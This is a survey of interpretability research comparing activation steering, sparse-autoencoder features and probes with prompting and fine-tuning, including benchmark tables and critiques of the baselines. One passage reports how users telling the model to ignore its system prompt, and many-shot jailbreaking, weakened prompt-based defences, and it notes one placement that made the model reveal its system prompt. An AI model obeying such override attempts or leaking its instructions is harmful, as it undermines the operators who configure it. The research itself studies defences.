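| New method, k and r fixed | 0.70 | 89.3 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| New method, tuned | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

On AxBench, tuning k and r accounted for 0.14 of the new method's 0.31-point lead over the best older one. With fixed settings it still led by 0.17 points, so the method itself probably helps. Across three models and four tasks, the fixed version beat all the older steering methods in 10 of 12 cases. On personality in the table, the fixed version narrowly lost and the tuned version won.

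Prompting stayed well ahead on AxBench for all three models. The tuned steering method beat it on truthfulness, personality and emotion, but the prompt was a short fixed instruction such as "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses". That wording suits AxBench, where the goal is to bring up a topic, better than it suits truthfulness, where the prompted Gemma model scored 71.9 and the unsteered one 79.5. Choosing between this prompt and no prompt would have raised the baseline to 79.5 and cut steering's lead from 20 points to 13. For personality on Qwen3-8B, tuned steering beat prompting by only 86.3 to 85.8, and the fixed version of steering lost to prompting with 84.2.

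Xenos and colleagues may also have favoured steering in how they chose the settings. They used cross-validation on the evaluation prompts and took the settings that performed best most often, so every evaluation prompt could influence the choice. AxBench avoided this by using separate instructions for choosing settings and for evaluation. The problem affects the comparison with prompting more than the comparison among steering methods, which were all tuned the same way. A human study confirmed the ranking of the new method and three older ones, but it did not include prompted answers.

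Scores from this study and the original AxBench are not directly comparable. On Gemma-2-9B, difference in means scored 0.48 in this study and 0.32 at the better of AxBench's two layers. This study used a different judge, longer answers and fewer concepts, and scaled steering strength differently.

### Suppression, attacks and long conversations

Prompting also scored higher than steering when the goal was to keep a concept out of the answer. In the RePS study's test, the user asked for the concept and each method was used to suppress it. On Gemma-3-12B, a system prompt scored 1.30 out of 2 and the RePS vector scored 1.04.

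The result reversed when users told the model to ignore its system prompt. With 20 simple rules as the targets, the prompt scored 0.43 on the same model and the vector scored 0.87. Telling the model to ignore its prompt doesn't remove a vector from its activations. The gap was larger on the 27-billion-parameter model, perhaps because models that follow instructions better are also more likely to obey a user who tells them to ignore the system prompt.

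The researchers tried two placements for the defensive prompt. Putting it after the user's message made it weaker against this attack, at 0.17. Against many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of the forbidden behaviour, the later placement worked much better than the earlier one and about as well as steering. If they had tested only the usual placement, steering would have seemed better in both cases. However, the later placement also made the model prone to reveal the system prompt.

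The effect of steering may also last longer in a conversation than the effect of prompting. Xenos and colleagues tested five concepts over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B. At the start, 93% of replies with a newer steering method both included the concept and were fluent, compared with 91% with a system prompt. By the end, the figures were 80% and 71%. Older steering methods did much worse than prompting, and the simplest fell to 10% because the model began to repeat itself. A steering vector acts on every new token, while a system prompt gets further away as the conversation grows. A tuned prompting baseline could repeat the instruction every few turns, using some extra tokens.

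## Did sparse autoencoders lose at steering because their features were badly chosen?

On AxBench, steering with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature scored 0.165 on average, compared with 0.894 for prompting. Wu and colleagues took care over their baselines, but several researchers argued that they under-tuned SAEs by steering with badly chosen features. The critics were partly right, because some SAE features steer much better than the average one and Wu and colleagues made little attempt to find them. However, the largest reported gains come partly from scoring SAEs on easier concepts, and none of the studies shows SAEs beating prompting.

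### Why the feature is a hyperparameter

The usual way to steer with an SAE, which AxBench followed, is to add a multiple of one feature's direction to the activations. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of AxBench, instead fix the feature's strength at a chosen value α. They encode the activation, replace the feature's strength z with α, decode the result, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Since the decoder is linear, the other features cancel out, leaving

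h ← h + (α − z)·d

where d is the feature's direction. This adds the same direction as AxBench does, but less of it at tokens where the feature is already active.

The result depends on the choice of feature, as well as the coefficient and the layer, and an SAE offers thousands of features. SAEs learn features without labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one represents. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAEs, publishes descriptions that a language model wrote after reading texts that activated each feature. AxBench took its concepts from these descriptions, so each concept came with a feature. The trained methods instead fitted a new vector to examples of each concept.

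A feature's description can be right about when the feature is active but still poorly predict the effect of amplifying it. The description can also be wrong or shallow. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that automatic descriptions tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor scores.

One variant, SAE-A, used labelled examples to search for the feature whose activation best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Its average steering score was 0.157, slightly worse than that of the original features. This suggests either that better features were rare or that detecting the concept was the wrong criterion for finding them.

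### Selecting features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that detection was the wrong criterion. They first find the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most favours, by multiplying it by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into word predictions. The feature's input score is the share of the tokens activating it most strongly that are on this list. To get the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature. They then calculate

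P = (1 − r/V) · p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank among all possible next tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in P caused by the amplification. It requires no labelled data and takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU.

The two scores are rarely both high. One feature in an early layer of Gemma-2 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature for "hair" in a later layer had an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. In general, features had high input scores in early layers and high output scores in late layers.

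Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2-9B, discarding features with low output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, published by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
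| Difference in means, AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| LoReFT, AxBench | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Prompting, AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement, but that compares their filtered scores with AxBench's published ones. The strictest filter raised the score over their own unfiltered rerun by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 was already present in the unfiltered rerun.

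Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores rose because they sampled different instructions or because ratings from a language model are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their averaging method may also matter. AxBench combines the three ratings for each response and then averages over responses, while Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over five responses before combining them. For example, if one response gets 2 for the concept, 0 for relevance to the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2, both score zero under AxBench's method. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, which combine to 1.2. Averaging first never gives a lower score than AxBench's method for the same ratings, so their SAE results are not directly comparable with the copied scores for ReFT-r1 and the other methods.

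### Filtering also removes concepts

Each feature in AxBench comes with its own concept, so discarding a feature also discards the concept the model was supposed to express. If an SAE scores 0.8 on 30 concepts and 0.1 on another 70, its average is 0.31. A filter that removes the 70 raises the average to 0.8 without improving the steering for any concept.

Arad and colleagues didn't rescore the other methods on the concepts that survived filtering, or report how many there were. In a separate test on randomly chosen features, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them. The surviving concepts are probably easier for every method, since a feature that strongly promotes particular words tends to represent a concept that a model can express by using those words. AxBench's public leaderboard, which Wu and colleagues maintain, nevertheless lists the filtered SAEs beside methods that were tested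 on every concept.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* has the same problem. It proposes another filter, which amplifies a feature after a neutral prompt and measures how much this changes the log probability of the most likely next token. It keeps the features that cause the largest changes in either direction. These are the average steering scores:

| Features | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
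|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Filtered by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Filtered by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The study reports an average gain of 52.52% over the output score, but the gains in the table are 41%, 37% and 13%. The higher figure may be an average of the percentages for individual SAEs. The comparison also favours the new filter. For each SAE, the researchers scored several sets of features, some with only one to five features, and kept the set that steered best. They don't describe using separate data for this choice. Small sets have noisy averages, so the best of many would look good even if the filter did nothing. The researchers also tested the output score at the set size that suited the new filter, not at its own best size.

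A more reliable finding from the study is that well-described features are not necessarily good for steering. The researchers measured how well a language model could use an SAE's feature descriptions to predict when the features would be active. The SAE with the better descriptions steered better in only about 65% of the pairs they compared.

### Changing the features while keeping the task

A proper test of feature choice keeps the target fixed and varies the features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) does this on three tasks: writing more positive text, avoiding toxic text, and answering from a supplied passage that contradicts what the model has learned. It combines a hundred or more features into one steering vector and compares four existing rules for choosing them. The rules rank features by how their activations differ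 between examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour.

The choice of rule sometimes mattered a lot. On the positive-text task with Llama-2-7B, the unsteered model succeeded 38% of the time, and the four rules gave 45%, 47%, 60% and 66%. An ordinary difference in means, without an SAE, gave 45%. A team that tried only the weakest rule would have concluded that the SAE added nothing, even though the strongest rule beat difference in means by more than 20 points. On Gemma-2-2B, the rules differed by less than six points on the same task.

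Liu and colleagues then tried to improve all four rules. SAEs often split one concept into several similar features, some of which rank low because they are seldom active. The new method keeps the total number of features the same, but combines the highest-ranked features with those whose directions are most similar to theirs, and gives these neighbours less weight. In 24 comparisons on the two models, it raised the success rate by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, with an average of 1.4. Unlike the old rules, the new method also required tuning the number of neighbours, and this extra tuning could account for some of the smaller gains.

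The largest gain was in avoiding toxic text on Llama-2-7B. When the researchers used the same rule to select more features, the model stopped producing meaningful text and its success rate became abnormally high, presumably because gibberish is seldom toxic. They therefore limited that rule to 100 features, and adding neighbours did not change the fluency score. The study has no prompting baseline, so it shows that feature choice matters for SAE steering but not whether the best choice can compete with prompting.

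### The Stack Exchange rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions with labels that people had written. Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". The researchers used 11 forums, on subjects from physics to cooking, and matched features to tags as follows:

1. For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a feature was active.
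2. They treated the feature as predicting a tag if this share exceeded a threshold, and tried 19 thresholds.
3. They scored each pair of feature and tag with an adjusted F1 score, which is high if the feature picks out most posts with the tag and few without it. The adjustment makes scores for common and rare tags comparable.
4. They dropped tags with too few posts, using a cutoff of 50, and features with an output score below 0.001.
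5. They kept the 50 best remaining pairs.

They tuned this procedure on one layer of Gemma-2-9B and seven forums, and kept another layer and four other forums for testing. This makes it less likely that they fitted the procedure to the final results.

For each of the 50 pairs, they steered the model on 20 instructions at 20 strengths, giving 400 responses per pair. They chose the strength on 15 instructions, scored it on the other five, and repeated this with many splits. AxBench had used only five instructions to choose among 14 strengths. In one successful example, a model steered towards alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly.

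On several forums, SAE steering scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA, which had scored around 0.6 on this model. SAE steering still scored below prompting. It also did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs, so the positive result depends on one model and its SAEs.

The comparison with LoRA is weak because LoRA's score was copied from AxBench, where it had to express different concepts. Prompting also scored clearly higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on Neuronpedia's descriptions, although nobody had tuned the prompts. This suggests that the new concepts were probably easier. "Baseball", for example, is a simpler target than "terms related to root in mathematical contexts". LoRA would probably have scored higher on the new concepts too. The procedure also picked out the tags that a feature already matched, whereas someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept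 may find that no feature matches it.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that clearer labels cannot explain the whole improvement. Prompting had a much higher concept rating than SAE steering on Neuronpedia's concepts, but most of that gap disappeared on the new tags. This is reasonable evidence that the selected features cause the model to mention their topics. But the rating cannot exceed 2, so easier concepts could also narrow the gap if prompting was already close to the maximum.

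In another experiment, they restored the original Neuronpedia descriptions of the features their procedure had selected. These features still steered better than random ones, so the improvement did not come only from rewriting the labels. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, which suggests that matching features to human labels can find good features without measuring their effect on the output. SAE-A also used labelled examples, but unlike their procedure, it started from AxBench's concepts and could not drop the difficult ones.

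Using human tags also gives up one of the main advantages of SAEs, which is that they can be used without labelled examples of the concept. LoRA and the trained steering vectors also need such examples, so a fair comparison would have to count the tagged posts as part of the SAE's labelled data.

### Did AxBench use one coefficient for every feature?

Jørgensen and Hansen also state that AxBench chose one steering strength and used it for all features, and that choosing a separate strength for each feature is fairer. But Wu and colleagues write in the AxBench paper that they chose the steering factor independently for every concept. The instructions in their code repository tell users to select the best factor on an evaluation set before running the test, but don't specify whether to do this separately for each concept. Arad and colleagues, who followed AxBench's setup, chose a separate factor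 for each one.

Even with a shared factor, the coefficients would have differed between features, because AxBench multiplies the factor by each feature's largest recorded activation. The rebuttal also contains evidence that the method of choosing the strength was not the main problem. Its researchers reran 100 random Neuronpedia features with their original descriptions and got scores largely consistent with AxBench's. If they tuned the strengths of these features the same way they tuned the features they had selected themselves, the better tuning did little for badly chosen features.

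### How much feature choice explains

Feature choice probably explains a substantial part of the SAEs' low average on AxBench, since many of the features had little useful effect on the output. The best estimates of how much it matters come from the rerun by Arad and colleagues, where filtering raised the score by 0.253 at layer 20 and 0.083 at layer 31 under the same judge and scoring. These gains reflect both better features and easier concepts, so the effect of feature choice alone is probably smaller.

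Poor feature choice does not explain the gap between SAEs and prompting. Even with the strictest filter and a more generous way of averaging, the SAE scored about half what prompting scored on the full set of concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen don't expect SAEs to close this gap in practical use. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and recommend it mainly for research, where it can confirm that a feature's effect matches its label.

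In a better test, researchers would fix the list of concepts first and then search for an SAE feature for each one. They would test every method on the full list, and concepts without a suitable feature would count against the SAE. The search would need its own limit, because trying ten candidate features at 14 strengths makes 140 settings per concept, ten times as many as AxBench gave any steering method. Researchers could use the output score to discard weak candidates with little compute, but they would still have to tune the other methods more as well.

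## Do sparse-autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes given equal effort?

Probes trained on sparse-autoencoder features usually don't beat ordinary probes given equal effort. Several teams have reported wins, but most came against weak baselines and shrank once someone strengthened them. The clearest exception is a system that finds personal data in English and Japanese messages.

An SAE computes its features from the raw activations, so an SAE probe has no information that an ordinary probe lacks. Researchers hoped SAE probes would still do better when labels were scarce or unreliable. For example, if one feature already represents spam, an SAE probe can find it from a few examples, while an ordinary probe has to find the right direction in a space of several thousand dimensions.

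### Early wins

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, trained both kinds of probe to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe rates a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The SAE probes did as well as the ordinary probes or slightly better on most synthetic prompts, and slightly worse on a dataset of human-written ones. Their advantage was larger on prompts in other languages and encodings, where the SAE probe reached 0.96 and the ordinary probe 0.90. The researchers called the work preliminary and described raw activations as a strong baseline.

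Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels then tested SAE probes on more than 60 datasets. They reported in a blog post that the SAE probes won 27% of comparisons across training sizes, 35% with fewer than 34 examples, and over 60% when many of the training labels were wrong. But they had used test scores to choose among the methods. In a later post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they explained that the wins on noisy datasets did not persist when they chose by validation score. They could not reliably tell in advance which method would do better.

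### The quiver of arrows

Their full study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), covers 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or a sentence is grammatical. The baselines were five types of probe on the activations of Gemma-2-9B: logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The researchers tried ten hyperparameter settings for each type. For the SAE probes, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes. They did this with three SAEs of different sizes, which gave six probes.

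They call their test a "quiver of arrows", where each arrow is a method that a practitioner could use. For each dataset, it works as follows:

1. Tune every baseline and record its best validation AUC.
2. Choose the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its test AUC.
3. Add the SAE probes to the set, choose again by validation AUC, and record the test AUC of the new choice.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

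Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on the validation data and an SAE probe scores 0.92, so the practitioner switches to the SAE probe. If the baseline would have scored 0.89 on the test data and the SAE probe scores 0.87, having the SAE probe available has lowered the practitioner's test score by 0.02. If no SAE probe had come first on the validation data, the practitioner would have kept the baseline and the test score would not have changed.

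This matches the decision someone building a classifier has to make. A method that does worse on average can still pass the test if validation scores show where it does better.

With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe came first on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, so they also tried four harder conditions:

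- Scarce data: between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Class imbalance: between 5% and 95% of the examples are positive.
- Label noise: up to half of the training labels are wrong.
- Covariate shift: the test examples differ in kind from the training examples, for instance because they are in another language.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the conditions. The researchers got the same result on Llama-3.1-8B in every condition they repeated, but they did not repeat covariate shift. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no significant improvement over time.

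Some of the researchers' choices favoured the SAEs. They narrowed down the SAEs by comparing average test scores across all datasets, and they admit that this leaked a little test information. The leak could only help the SAE probes, which makes their poor results more convincing. On the other hand, including six SAE probes gave the practitioner six chances to be misled by a lucky validation score. The researchers therefore also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the SAE probe still did worse on average.

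The choice of layer favoured the baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there. A commenter on the later blog post objected that a concept might be a single clean feature at some other layer. At layer 20, an ordinary probe could still combine many weakly related directions, but an SAE probe limited to a few features could not. The commenter suggested adding each method at several layers to the quiver. Someone replied that the objection was fair but that the change probably would not make a big difference.

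### When validation scores mislead

The quiver test works only if the validation data resemble the test data. Wrong labels break this condition. Suppose the classes are balanced and a share ρ of the validation labels is wrong at random. A probe with a true AUC of A will then have an expected validation AUC of

(1 − 2ρ)A + ρ

If 30% of the labels are wrong, probes with true AUCs of 0.90 and 0.85 will average 0.66 and 0.64, so the better probe's average lead shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02. With about 200 validation examples, as in this study, chance can easily hide a difference that small.

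For label noise, Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, reasoning that a practitioner with bad labels would use whatever had worked best elsewhere. The SAE probe outperformed logistic regression on many individual datasets but not on average. The earlier blog post had found its largest advantage for SAEs with noisy labels, but it used a wider SAE and a different form of regularization, so the result may depend on these choices.

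Covariate shift causes a similar problem, because the validation data come from the old distribution. In another direct comparison on eight datasets, logistic regression usually generalised better than the SAE probe. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. The feature did not activate on the French phrase at all. In the earlier post, they had blamed similar failures on the SAEs' mostly English training data.

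On very small datasets, most methods get a perfect validation score, so the choice between them depends on how the researchers break ties. They broke ties in favour of the SAE probes, but the probes still did not help on average.

### The pooling episode

All these probes used only the last token of each text, whereas Bricken and colleagues had got their best results on synthetic prompts by pooling over all the tokens. For each feature, they took its highest activation anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this max-pooling, SAE probes suddenly looked much better:

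| SAE probe | Baseline | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

The improvement in the second row came partly from letting only one side use the whole text. In the third row, the baseline could also use an attention probe, which learns which tokens to look at. If x_t is the activation at token t, its score is

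Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a = softmax(x · q)

The vector v detects the concept, and q sets how much weight each token gets. Validation score then determined which of its two options each side used.

On a task of recognising places in Manhattan, the last-token baseline had a test AUC of 0.780 and the best SAE probe 0.805, but the attention probe reached 0.872. The best SAE probe still won on a few tasks, such as recognising texts about digestive diseases, where it scored 0.686, compared with 0.618 for the last-token baseline and 0.655 for the attention probe. The three win rates correspond to only 1, 9 and 4 wins out of the 46 datasets listed in Kantamneni and colleagues' detailed results, although they describe a sample of 60.

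Bricken and colleagues had also pooled their baseline's inputs, taking the maximum of each raw activation coordinate across tokens. Max-pooling suits SAE features better than raw activations. An SAE feature is zero on most tokens, so its maximum shows whether the concept appeared anywhere. A single raw coordinate usually means little, because concepts correspond to directions across many coordinates. Suppose a concept lies along the direction (1, −1), and two tokens have activations (3, −2) and (−1, 4). The first token scores 5 for the concept and the second −5. Taking the maximum of each coordinate gives (3, 4), which scores −1, so the strong signal at the first token is lost.

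Kantamneni and colleagues report that max-pooling raw activations works poorly. It beat using the last token on Bricken and colleagues' synthetic prompts but not on their human ones, so it was a reasonable first attempt at a baseline. Bricken and colleagues themselves suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of probe.

### Other wins with pooled features

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, also found that SAE probes beat ordinary ones on tasks such as detecting jailbreaks and toxic text. They summed each feature's activations over all tokens, set the sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and used every feature. Their probe on raw activations used only the last token, so the comparison had the same imbalance as the second row of the table.

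Kantamneni and colleagues tested this conversion to ones and zeros and found that it made SAE probes worse, but they took maximums instead of sums and used only 128 features, so they did not test the whole recipe. They concede that further optimisation might put SAE probes ahead, but argue that baselines should get the same effort. In a survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that both teams examined pooling, so pooling alone cannot explain why the teams disagree. To find the cause, someone would have to run both recipes with the same model, data, feature selection and classifier.

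Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI found in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* that max-pooled SAE probes beat ordinary probes on GPT-4o, in tasks that included detecting harassment, violence and incorrect answers. They pooled by taking the last token or the maximum, so an attention probe might have narrowed this gap too. The SAE also had to be trained on more than 140 billion tokens, which a count of probe settings doesn't include. When extra inference compute was available, they instead recommended asking the model about the category in a prompt and then training an ordinary probe on the resulting activations.

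Tillman and Mossing tuned regularization separately for each kind of probe. The best value of C (higher values mean weaker regularization) was 0.1 for SAE probes and 0.001 for ordinary ones, so using one value for both could have determined which kind performed better. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* fixed C at 1 for both in its main results, because it used as few as one positive example and had none to set aside for validation. The best values may differ between models, but its rankings of SAE and linear probes are weaker evidence than a tuned comparison.

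### Detecting harmful requests at Google DeepMind

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) from Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained SAE probes to recognise harmful requests, a task with direct safety value, and tested them on new datasets and jailbreaks. They expected a probe with only a few SAE features to generalise better because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

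Instead, the ordinary linear probe did better, with an AUC of about 0.999 on the new data. Probes on a single SAE feature did much worse. With about 20 features, SAE probes did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of data but were noticeably worse on the new kinds. The team then fine-tuned the SAEs on chat conversations, in case the originals had missed features that matter in chat, but this closed only about half of the gap.

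They also trained a linear probe on each SAE's reconstruction of the activations. On the new data, it scored 0.048 below a probe on the original activations, or 0.039 below with a fine-tuned SAE, so the SAEs had lost some of the relevant information. The ordinary probe was almost perfect, which left little room for SAE probes to beat it on this task, but they could have matched it.

Because of this and negative results from other groups, including those on SAE steering, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They still found SAEs useful for checking data. Through one feature, they discovered that only the harmless examples contained questions, and they removed such clues before the final comparison. Without this SAE-based cleaning, the ordinary probe might have learned the clues and generalised less well.

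Kantamneni and colleagues similarly used an SAE feature to discover that, in a dataset of human and AI-written texts, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They later found the same pattern without an SAE by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active. In their blog post, they say using the SAE was considerably easier in practice because the tools already existed.

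### A win on real messages

*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, published in October 2025 by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a better result for SAE probes. It describes probes that find names, addresses and other personal data in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese company. For privacy reasons, the team trained the probes on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. The SAE probes found more of the personal data in the real messages than ordinary probes or attention probes did. Rakuten then deployed the SAE probes, although a small fine-tuned classifier did as well or better.

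The baselines were not obviously neglected. The team tried three kinds of classifier on both raw activations and SAE features, used the best one for each, and searched extensively over settings for the attention probes. The task also required classifying each token separately, so pooling over a whole text could not have caused the SAE probes' win.

Language may partly explain Goodfire's result. In tests on synthetic data, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on Japanese and mixed messages but not on English ones. Goodfire had trained its main SAE on both languages, while the SAEs whose features failed on French had seen mostly English. Training an SAE on unlabelled text in the right language may therefore give its probe an advantage that a small labelled dataset cannot provide. Goodfire also suggests that its smaller SAE and the large difference between synthetic and real messages may have helped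 the SAE probes.

### Would a perfect SAE win?

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so some researchers build artificial activations from features they choose. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), ordinary probes detected the true features with an average F1 score of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. The ordinary probes had two million labelled activations, and SAEs are least likely to win when labels are plentiful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in a different artificial dataset. Current SAEs may therefore lose partly because they learn the wrong features.

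Even with a perfect SAE, an SAE probe might lose to an ordinary probe on some tasks. If "harmful intent" is a mixture of many simpler concepts, a probe limited to a few features cannot represent it, while an ordinary probe can. Smith and colleagues say that, in hindsight, they are unsure whether an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of data. The negative results therefore matter more to people who want to detect a concept they can already label than to people using SAEs to find concepts nobody thought to look for.

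*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that if a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, an ordinary probe can fail on combinations of concepts missing from its training data. In one test, the training data paired the first concept with the second and the second with the third, and linear probes failed when the first and third appeared together. The paper suggests improving how SAEs learn features and infer which ones are active, instead of giving up on sparse features.

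## How should labelled data be matched between representation methods and fine-tuning?

Methods that read or edit a model's activations are often compared with fine-tuning and prompting, but the methods rarely use the same amount of labelled data. A fair comparison requires counting every label each method uses, giving all methods access to the same examples, and repeating the experiment at several data sizes, but few published comparisons do all three.

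### What belongs in the budget

The labelled-data budget includes the training set and any labels used to choose a layer, feature, prompt or threshold. Setting a threshold can take more labels than training. If a monitor may flag only 1% of harmless requests, and the validation set contains 200 of them, the threshold depends on the two or three with the highest scores. A probe trained on 20 examples might need hundreds more labelled examples before anyone could safely use it.

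Even an untrained method can use labels. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tried four prompts with each language model and kept the one that did best on about 1,900 labelled development examples. They call this zero-shot prompting because the prompt contains no examples, but they still used labels to choose the prompt.

Examples written by a stronger model also count as labelled data, even when they are almost free. GPT-4o-mini wrote the AxBench responses that contain each concept, and Wu and colleagues put the cost of a concept's 144 training examples at about $0.008. Ten times as many would have cost about eight cents, so the limit of 144 was a choice. Training on such examples can also teach a method the stronger model's judgement. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data for McKenzie and colleagues, so a probe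 could learn how GPT-4o applies the label "high-stakes", while a prompted model had only a short instruction.

It is less clear whether to count the unlabelled text that an SAE learns from. Nobody counts the text that the language model learned from, and one SAE can serve thousands of concepts, whereas each new concept needs new labels. But the text can give an SAE probe an advantage over its baseline, as may have happened with Goodfire's bilingual SAE on Japanese messages. It is probably best to report the unlabelled text separately. If it comes from the same domain as the test, the fine-tuned model should be allowed to train on it too. An SAE feature's automatic description is closer to a label written by a stronger model than to unlabelled text.

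### AxBench's detection test

Besides steering, AxBench tests how well methods detect 500 concepts at each of its four sites. For each concept, a method can learn from 144 examples, half with the concept and half without. It then scores about 72 new texts, some of which contain a word related to the concept but used in a different sense. These are the average AUCs, which AxBench calls AUROC:

| Method | What it learns from the 144 examples | AUC |
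|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | A direction | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | A direction | 0.940 |
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini | Nothing | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labels | Which feature to use | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | A weight for each word | 0.914 |
| Plain SAE feature | Nothing | 0.695 |

How far SAEs fall behind depends on whether they can use the labels. The plain feature, which doesn't use them, scores 0.247 below difference in means. When Wu and colleagues used the same labelled examples to choose the feature, the gap shrank to 0.025. Someone with 144 labels should therefore compare the chosen feature (0.917) with difference in means (0.942). Someone with no labels should compare the plain feature (0.695) with the prompt (0.929), although GPT-4o-mini may have been better at recognising concepts in text it had written itself.

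A classifier trained on the labels can also do well without the model's activations. The bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words, almost matched the selected SAE feature.

The table has no fine-tuned classifier because Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models only for steering. Their fine-tuning baselines trained only on the 72 examples with the concept, while difference in means also used the 72 without it. Their language-modelling objective could not use these negative examples, but other objectives, such as RePS, can learn from them. Wu and colleagues also ran full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts and only on the smaller model, so its average is not comparable with averages over 500 concepts.

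### Learning curves that cross

A comparison at a single data size can be misleading because methods learn at different speeds. A probe has few weights, so it often learns quickly and then stops improving. A fine-tuned model may start slowly and end up better. Suppose that a probe trained on D labelled examples has an AUC of

0.90 − 8/(20 + D)

and a fine-tuned model has an AUC of

0.96 − 92/(200 + D)

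The probe and the fine-tuned model both start at 0.5. With AxBench's 144 examples, the probe reaches 0.85 and the fine-tuned model 0.69. Both reach 0.89 at 1,180 examples, and at 8,000 the fine-tuned model leads by 0.95 to 0.90. Two teams, one testing with 144 examples and the other with 8,000, would correctly report opposite results.

In experiments, too, the better method can depend on the number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained two types of probe on 20 models, using between 32 and a million labels. One type reads a single layer at the last token. The other reads every layer at every token, and on a 7-billion-parameter model it has almost thirty times as many weights. For judging whether statements were true, the simpler probe was better on a 32-billion-parameter model up to about 9,100 labels, and the larger probe was better after that. On models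 of 7 billion parameters or fewer, the crossover came somewhere between 10,000 and 32,000 labels.

For the larger type of probe, Wu and Wei fitted the formula

E = E₀ + (0.5 − E₀) · B/(B + D√N)

where E is 1 − AUC, E₀ is the lowest error the probe can reach on that model, N is the number of parameters in billions, and B is a constant for each task and model family. Because of the √N, probes on larger models need fewer labels. On the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, the probe needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best score. On the largest, with 72 billion, it needed about 240. A study of how much data two methods need should therefore use the same underlying model for both.

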